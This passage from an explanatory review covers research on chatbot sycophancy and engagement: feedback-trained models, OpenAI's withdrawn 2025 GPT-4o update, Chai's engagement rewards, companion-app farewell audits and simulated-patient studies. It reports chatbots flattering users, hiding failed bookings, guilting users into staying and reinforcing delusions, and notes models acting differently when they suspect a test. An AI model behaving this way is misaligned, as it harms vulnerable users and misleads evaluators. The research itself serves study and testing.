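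A standard sycophancy benchmark again missed most of the change. The Qwen models' scores moved by at most about 4 points, while the rate at which they cleared people who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The main limitations, simulated users and a small model, are similar to those of the 2024 study. The tests also covered only single replies.

### When users can't see the result

User feedback can also damage a model's competence. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted up to a simulated year. In most of them, the model shopped in a simulated online store and took regular tests scored from 0 to 100.

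Models judged against the true result raised their average score from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long version, the model judged its own work but also received the user's reaction, and the average score ended at 5.

Kongsilp then built a separate model to identify successful attempts from users' reactions. An early version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp tried the next version with users who had more human habits, including politeness after a failure, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. In each of those three, the separate model had misclassified between one and three polite goodbyes as approval. One of these goodbyes came from a shopper who told the assistant "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without buying anything.

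A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the scores of the runs that learned from the true result. By day 60 these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had only about two usable lessons a day, while the runs with the true result had 20 or more. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

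In the last experiment, the assistant handled customer service, and customers couldn't see whether it had made the right changes in the company's database. The reader correctly interpreted customers' thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. In runs that used the true result instead, it also fell, to 13%, so bad feedback explains at most part of the decline.

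Like the users in the 2024 booking conversations, these customers couldn't see the result of the assistant's work. The booking chatbot learned to hide failures, while this assistant trained on failures that customers had thanked it for. People who rate emotional support often can't see its result either.

The shopping runs suggest that user feedback can help when people can check the result and give a clear verdict, but the gains were modest. Before training, the models completed a purchase in only 19% of test tasks, and they mostly learned to complete purchases. The products they bought didn't match the requests any better. Most conditions had only three to five runs, and Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers. The third reader also had an advantage because its labelling guide included an example much like the goodbyes that had misled the second reader.

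### How much sycophancy comes from preferences

Even if user feedback can make a model sycophantic, it may not be the main cause of sycophancy in ordinary chatbots. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Such models first learn to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches them to imitate example answers, and preference training makes preferred answers more likely.

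The researchers ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each model. In all nine comparisons, the score after fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a benchmark of social sycophancy, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before fine-tuning, 74.5% after it, and 73.7% after preference training. The later stages still mattered in some cases. OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

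Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three models. But within the preference data, preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three, so preference training favoured agreement to some degree.

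A strong objection to ruling out preferences as a cause is that larger models, which had already had preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also did not study repeated training on ratings from a product's own users, a signal OpenAI had added in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Their results therefore limit the share of today's sycophancy that user ratings can explain, but they don't contradict the 2024 finding that such ratings can corrupt a model that starts out well behaved.

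Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined human preferences directly in three large public datasets. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but in all three the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

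The exceptions matter for emotional support. When users made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, the difference reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which uses recruited annotators, it was −2.3 points. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't show whether the conjecture is correct.

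Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony favoured not correcting users even when they had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with instructions that emphasised a value and others with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies and the second in 36.9%. The gap grew throughout training, but it was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

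They found a larger effect without any training. When they placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A long technical conversation between the profile and the question reduced the increase to about 2.4 points. Because the profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to invite agreement, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, and the effect in everyday use could be smaller. Still, stored notes about a user can make a chatbot more agreeable even if its developer never trains it on user feedback.

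## Company records and audits of chatbots in use

Experiments with simulated users can show that training on approval could corrupt a model, but a company's own records are needed to show whether this has happened in a product. OpenAI published two accounts of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 after the model became noticeably more sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the withdrawn model flattered people, validated their doubts,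 fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of OpenAI's two accounts.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

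OpenAI has not said how much each signal counts, but an invented example shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, and two new signals each score them 0.5 and 0.8. On the primary signal alone, the candid reply wins by 0.2. If one new signal is added and makes up a quarter of the total, the candid reply still wins, by 0.075. If both are added, each at a quarter, the flattering reply wins by 0.05. A developer who tested the new signals one at a time would have seen the candid reply win both times. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own, although not all of them were reward signals. One was memory, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

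OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment" and published no comparison of the update with and without each change. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause and fits the theory and the training experiments, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift it explains. There is also some doubt about how new the signal was, because OpenAI describes it as an addition in the longer account but mentions thumbs ratings in the shorter one as something it already used to teach its models.

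OpenAI had changed the weights before release, so the model was not learning from its users during those few days. The case shows that a retrained update can be more sycophantic than the version it replaces, but not that sycophancy builds up slowly over many updates. OpenAI gave no figure for the size of the change. The quick reversal also depended on the change being obvious. If the same shift had been spread over ten updates, it might never have stood out.

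### Why the checks missed it

Before an update like this one, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test.

OpenAI's offline evaluations are fixed sets of prompts that measure qualities such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but the company had not yet made that work part of the release process.

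Expert testing came closest to catching the problem. Experienced staff talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly look for it.

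The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Its account doesn't include results for this update, but the model presumably passed, because the company runs its safety checks before it starts an A/B test. Tests for malicious use would not catch a model that praises an ordinary user's bad plan.

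In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns, and later concluded that these were the wrong signals for detecting sycophancy. Besides the statistical limits of its small size, the test had a built-in weakness, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings as evidence that the model was good. If flattery earns thumbs-up ratings, it raises the model's scores in both training and the test.

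OpenAI then released the update because it had good metrics, even though a few testers felt uneasy about it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, to add sycophancy tests to the release process, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with the kind that Carroll and colleagues imagined, where an assistant soothes Alice out of changing her diet and leaves her satisfied.

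OpenAI's work on the problem continued past the rollback. After it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company still listed sycophancy and emotional reliance among the areas it was trying to improve.

### Deliberate optimisation at Chai

OpenAI had not aimed for flattery, but Chai Research openly aimed for longer conversations. Its 2023 paper reports what happened when the company tried to increase different measures of engagement.

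Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests for at least twelve hours, comparing conversation lengths on the plain chatbot and on the version with a reward model. When a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test with groups of at least 10,000 new users and tracked how many kept using the app over the next 30 days.

One of these longer tests compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would keep chatting. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third predicted both. The table shows the change relative to the plain chatbot.

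| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model trained to keep people talking lengthened conversations most and did least to bring people back. Choosing replies that users would accept barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by roughly twice as much. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points, so the first model does seem worse at retention than the other two, while the second and third may not differ. A company that wants users to return next month therefore does not necessarily gain by prolonging tonight's conversations. This is evidence against the simplest worry about engagement, that commercial pressure always favours chatbots that try to keep users talking.

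Explicit ratings were a weak training signal. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%.

Parts of the paper are unfinished, with an X in place of some results. Its abstract gives the largest increase in conversation length as 70%, but the highest figure in its tables and text is 54%, from a test that also switched to a better chatbot. More importantly, Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations and return visits as signs of enjoyment and did not measure whether anyone was better off. They also proposed a "data fly-wheel", retraining the chatbot and the reward model in turn on recent conversations. That would be an adaptive system trained for engagement, but the paper has no results from one.

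### Companion apps when users say goodbye

Most makers of companion apps publish nothing comparable, so outsiders have to test the products. De Freitas and colleagues, whose experiment found that manipulative farewells keep people chatting, took those farewells from an audit of real apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot, say it was leaving, and record the reply. They repeated this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then classified the replies.

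The share of manipulative replies to goodbyes was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, the wellness app, had none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and roughly one in eight described holding the user back or refusing permission to go. In logs from real users, 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, contained a goodbye, and the share rose above half in the longest conversations.

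The audit can't separate designed from learned behaviour, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the origin of the replies to future research. A third possibility is that users wrote the behaviour into some of the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters that the app displayed, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters made by its users. A character written as a jealous lover may refuse to say goodbye without any decision by the company or any effect of training. If such characters hold people's attention, they may also become popular and be shown to more users. The product as a whole would then drift towards engagement while the model's weights stayed the same. The audit did not test this, which would require the characters' instructions and a record of their popularity.

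The contrast with Flourish is suggestive, but Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways. It offers a single wellness companion, it sold no premium add-ons at the time, and it operates as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. Chai is the only company known to have selected replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps other than Flourish. Perhaps its method favours interesting replies over clinging ones. The researchers also reached Chai through a programming interface instead of the app, and the two may not behave alike. The audit took place only once, so it cannot show whether any app was getting better or worse.

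Two further experiments bear on whether a company would notice the harm. In one, with 1,160 American adults, "before you go, I want to say one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. In the other, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from an imaginary app and said how they would react. The reply in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. After the "one more thing" reply, it was 43, about the same as after a neutral farewell. That reply did not make people more likely to warn others either, even though they rated it as more manipulative. In the original experiment, it had kept people chatting longest. A company that watched usage and complaints would therefore see longer chats and no sign of harm.

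### Attachment to GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and TechRadar reported that users were angry again. The model stayed available to developers.

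OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers because some of them needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and most people use the default model. Even so, 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

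The protest is good evidence that attachment exists, but not of how common it is, because nobody compared the number of protesters with the number of users who didn't mind. It also doesn't show that attachment is harmful, since people may miss a warm model because it helped them. The protesters weren't defending the April 2025 update, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before.

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They searched for words related to sycophancy, so the collection is not a sample of ordinary users. Many people found the flattery irritating, and some compared their reliance on it to an addiction. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, deliberately sought affirmation. Users also compared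 versions, but not always reliably. One wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that later versions became too agreeable. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's record, which shows that the company withdrew an April release because it was too agreeable.

OpenAI reports that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It later described GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. User approval can therefore change a product through its designers' ordinary decisions, even without thumbs ratings in the reward signal. A warmth setting that users pick is less worrying than a default that nobody chose, but a model's most vocal supporters may be the people most attached to it.

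### How many users show signs of trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often people show signs of serious distress or heavy reliance while using ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
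| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The same person can appear in more than one row. Of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. It warned that the results could change materially as its methods improved. Because these conditions are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged one in every thousand unaffected users would produce a rate of about 0.1% from false positives alone, more than the estimate for psychosis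 and mania. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find enough true cases, but gave no error rates. The detector also misses people, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused any of this. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who don't use one. The estimates are also snapshots, so they don't show trends or whether the weekly 0.15% is made up of the same people each time. If the people differ from week to week, the share over a year would be far larger. Someone who relies on the chatbot slightly more each month, and sees friends slightly less, might not show a recognisable sign in any particular week. OpenAI could look for such a pattern by following the same accounts over several months.

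### Launch tests since 2025

In the same announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. The first results are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests at release. Another language model graded each reply, and the score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies. Between the August and October versions of the default model, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health.

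OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models did badly, so the earlier scores are low partly by design and do not describe ordinary use. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations saw a smaller improvement. When the conversations were about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, whereas the automated scores imply a fall of about 95% since August. The two comparisons use different older models, so the gap is not exact, but it is a reason to doubt that a score of 0.976 means the problem is nearly solved. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

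OpenAI says in its GPT-5.1 system card that its offline tests of this kind typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, and the new model has to write the next reply. This is a demanding test of whether a model will follow a conversation that has gone wrong, but it does not show whether the new model would have led the user there itself, because it did not write the earlier replies. A long conversation also differs from long-term use, in which the user comes back after a night's sleep, the system has updated its notes, and the user's life has changed a little.

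The tests have since become broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18, and that OpenAI trained it not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The company also tested a safeguard for self-harm and violence that combines warning signs from several conversations. The danger in those cases is that a user will do something drastic, whereas reliance develops differently. The card also covers mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

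In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) said that most evaluations in this field had focused on emergencies. OpenAI developed the new benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts, and it also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. A chatbot can do harm on these subjects by being agreeable, because nothing in the conversation looks like a crisis. The following month, OpenAI included the benchmark in the tests reported in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

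Outside testers have begun to check such results. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions that several companies released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users who were obviously in crisis but still sometimes had trouble with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people seek support from ChatGPT and Claude, which made the simulated users more realistic. The conversations averaged about 20 messages each, far fewer than a regular user might exchange with a chatbot in a week.

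Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's November 2026 system card and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a good score on emotional reliance may be a poor guide to how it treats someone who has talked to it every evening for months.

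## Simulated conversations: how a fixed model's behaviour shifts over many turns

OpenAI's tests of long conversations usually start from a transcript that has already gone wrong. Several research groups have studied how conversations reach that point by having language models play the users from the first message.

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input, so its behaviour can shift during a conversation even though its weights are fixed. After five replies that agree with the user, a sixth is a plausible continuation. Users who feel understood also often say more, and in stronger terms, which gives the model more extreme statements to agree with.

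Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, call the harmful form of this process a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which replies that would help most people reinforce the thoughts or habits that keep a particular person unwell. In one example from their preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks about contamination and the chatbot reassures them. The brief relief rewards asking, so the user asks again and keeps checking. In another, a user with psychosis believes that the neighbours are watching. The chatbot agrees, the user feels understood and shares a more elaborate theory, and further agreement strengthens the delusion. The OCD loop fits the definition of engagement-seeking behaviour because it brings the user back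 without helping, even if nobody trained the chatbot for engagement.

### SIM-VAIL

To look for such loops, Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, an automated test in which one language model plays a troubled user, a chatbot answers, and another model scores the answers. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also wanted one of six things from the chatbot:

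- agreement with a belief
- permission or help to do something risky
- reassurance that would let them avoid something they feared
- closeness with the chatbot
- agreement that their symptoms were nothing serious
- admiration for an extreme state of mind

The combinations made 30 simulated users. Each had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and draw out harmful replies, but not to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation stopped after ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply), or earlier if the model playing the user judged that it had achieved its aim. The median conversation had eight turns.

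The scoring models rated the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions related to mental health. These included sycophancy, reinforcing unhealthy beliefs, inviting dependence, encouraging avoidance, mishandling self-harm and concerning behaviour overall.

Concerning behaviour increased with turn number (F = 518, p < 0.001). Chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the F statistic doesn't measure how large the increase was. Scores climbed more steeply with users who had mania or psychosis than with the other three groups. They also rose earlier and more sharply when users wanted closeness with the chatbot or admiration for an extreme state. The model that scored individual turns was given each exchange on its own, so the trend can't come from earlier turns affecting how it scored later ones. But this method may understate concerning behaviour towards users with OCD, because a tenth reassurance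 can look as harmless as the first.

Not every conversation got worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped the conversations by how their scores changed over the turns and found four patterns: scores stayed low, climbed gradually, jumped soon after the first turn, or rose and then fell. The groups overlap a good deal, so they are only a rough description.

The simulated users were trying to get harmful replies, so the rise might come from their growing pressure and not from anything the chatbot carried forward from earlier turns. Two further experiments help to separate these causes, using 482 conversations that continued after a reply scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. In one, the researchers replaced the user message just before that reply with a calmer one, and the chatbot's answer became much safer. In the other, they replaced the reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation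 continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version, and the difference did not clearly fade.

This is direct evidence that one reply can affect later ones without any change in weights. The effect is modest, and weaker than the effect of changing the user's message. The result also does not separate out the model's tendency to repeat itself, because the simulated user also reacted to the safer reply and may have calmed down.

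### Differences between chatbots, and how far to trust the scores

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Some models behaved much the same with every simulated user, but GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the Gemini models varied more, so a chatbot's average can hide a serious weakness with one kind of patient. Models scored lower with mentally healthy simulated users than with vulnerable ones who had the same six aims.

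Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-scoring chatbot, also played the users and scored individual turns, while a related Claude model scored whole conversations. The researchers therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.90, which is still below GPT-5's score in the main test, but the two scores come from different judges. A separate check found that models gave their own replies lower scores for concerning behaviour than other judges did.

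To validate the scores, 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two doctors rating the same exchange agreed slightly less, at 0.41. The automated judge is therefore about as reliable as a single doctor, but single doctors were not very reliable at this task. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist, but a psychiatrist on the research team rated a third of the whole conversations and agreed more closely with the judge (0.73). The doctors rated 80% of the exchanges as at least broadly plausible.

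A maker can run a test like this before release, using the same 30 simulated users for the old and new versions. A trial with real patients could not match users this exactly. The result applies only to the version tested, so each retrained update needs a new run. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the chatbots through programming interfaces, which lacked the stored memory and some of the safeguards of consumer products. They warn against using the scores to predict an individual's outcome.

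### Scripted users and users who adapt

How quickly a chatbot fails depends on how the simulated user behaves. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of seeking help, using 50 virtual patients who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. In the static version, a patient followed a planned path from everyday worries to more demanding requests, whatever the chatbot replied. In the adaptive one, the patient studied each reply and pressed wherever the chatbot seemed to be giving way.

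A conversation ended when the chatbot crossed a boundary set out in the patient's profile. One patient, a newly sober father who distrusted the health system, wanted the chatbot to act as his private sponsor. Gemini agreed to nightly, confidential check-ins, which counted as a breach.

The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of static conversations and 88% of adaptive ones. When they did, the first breach came on average at turn 9.21 with static patients and turn 4.64 with adaptive ones. About half the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious patient they would definitely be fine. Cheng and colleagues point out that such promises can strengthen reassurance-seeking in people with panic disorder or OCD. Direct medical advice was comparatively rare.

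The high breach rate does not by itself show that boundaries erode. A chatbot with a constant 10% chance of failing at each turn would also fail in 88% of 20-turn conversations. But its first failure would come at about turn 7 on average, so the later average with static patients suggests that the risk increased during those conversations. The script also became more demanding, so the increase may have come from the requests. GPT-5.2 wrote the profiles, played the patients and judged the breaches, and the researchers manually reviewed only a sample of the results.

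*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite trend in simulations based on 18 reported cases in which a chatbot appeared to have contributed to serious harm. The cases covered addiction to chatbots, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers varied the users' age, gender and income to create 2,160 scenarios, and wrote the users' messages in advance to follow the clinical stages of each condition. Four models replied to these messages, producing 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini then classified each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or doing neither.

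It classified 37% of the replies as making things worse. But replies mostly improved as the crisis deepened. Among non-neutral replies, the share that helped rose from 52% in the first stage to 65% in the fourth, then fell to 49% in a fifth stage that only the homicide scenarios had. GPT-5 did much better than the other models, and a model used for companionship and role-play did worst.

Both trends can hold. Late in the scripted conversations, users described their symptoms openly, and models may recognise an open crisis more easily than a hint of one. SIM-VAIL's users could change their approach in response to the chatbot and kept trying to get a harmful reply. How a fixed model's behaviour changes over a conversation therefore depends on what the user does, and the trend can differ between conversations.

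Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, when distress was less obvious, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because those stages supplied about half of the messages. The classifier was also given each scenario's intended ending, but not the earlier messages in the conversation. It might therefore have marked a cheerful reply to a lonely child as harmful because the scenario ended with the child becoming dependent, information the chatbot did not have. No clinicians checked the classifications.

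The results for addiction bear most directly on engagement. Excluding neutral replies, the models made things worse 55% of the time, tied with homicide for the highest rate of any condition. In one scenario, a child calls the chatbot her secret best friend and later arrives late for ballet because she would rather practise with it. One group of about 2,400 harmful replies, nearly all in addiction scenarios, kept the conversation light-hearted and did not respond to the user's distress. More than half came in the first stage, when friendly and harmful replies are hardest to tell apart.

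### Simulated weeks of therapy

These studies all simulate a single continuous conversation. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the time between sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro played 15 patients with alcohol use disorder. After every reply, it updated scores from 1 to 5 for ten aspects of the patient's mental state, including hopelessness and confidence in staying sober. Between weekly sessions, a language model wrote an account of the patient's week and decided whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse.

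The simulated patients met six "therapists", including a deliberately cruel chatbot and a government booklet about drinking. The researchers completed only 369 of the 720 planned sessions, because patients dropped out or died by suicide in the simulation. The table shows the totals for every therapist except the cruel chatbot. "Therapy instructions" told a model to follow a crisis protocol and use motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change. A "breakdown" is an episode of severe psychological decompensation, such as losing touch with reality.

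| Therapist | Adverse outcomes | Breakdowns in a session | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no therapy instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, therapy instructions | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, therapy instructions | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

ChatGPT did significantly worse on adverse outcomes with the therapy instructions than without them, so standing instructions can also change a fixed model's behaviour, and not always as intended. The differences in suicides were too small to be statistically significant. Every patient using the cruel chatbot dropped out after one session. These patients had fewer self-harm crises than the other chatbots' patients, probably because they left before a crisis could develop, so a maker that counted only crises might have thought this chatbot the safest.

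Steenstra and colleagues traced many of the breakdowns to co-rumination, in which two people keep going over a problem without moving towards a solution. One patient compared depression to a flooded mine, and Character.AI's chatbot suggested feeling along the walls for a way out. The patient answered each suggestion with a bleaker version of the mine, and finally said there was no "me" left to do the feeling. The chatbot kept to the metaphor throughout, and many people would probably consider each of its replies an attempt to help.

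The simulated patients may have contributed to this pattern in ways that real people would not. Nine evaluators with backgrounds in psychology, medicine or nursing rated the simulations' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average, but one described a session as two AIs stuck in a loop, arguing through metaphors. The booklet's poor result is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect how a language model imagines someone reading a booklet alone.

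The design cannot show that a risky reply causes harm, because a language model generated what happened to the patients afterwards. When a simulated patient died by suicide after a bad session, that was one model's prediction of the effect of another model's words. Steenstra and colleagues argue that a dangerous reply is still a reason to keep a chatbot off the market, however unrealistic the patient. This is persuasive for failures, since the chatbot did write those words, but a chatbot that does well with simulated patients may still fail with real ones.

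### Stored memory and user profiles

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chat histories to measure how past conversations and stored profiles affect sycophancy. Over two weeks, 38 students at American colleges each asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

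Each model answered without any context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
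| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, as Jain and colleagues note. If so, a company could reduce sycophancy by rewording that instruction, without retraining the model or deleting users' stored memories. The result for GPT 5.1 also suggests that a model can use personal context without becoming more agreeable.

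Some of the effect did not depend on the user. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and by 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when unrelated conversations of the same length replaced the students' histories.

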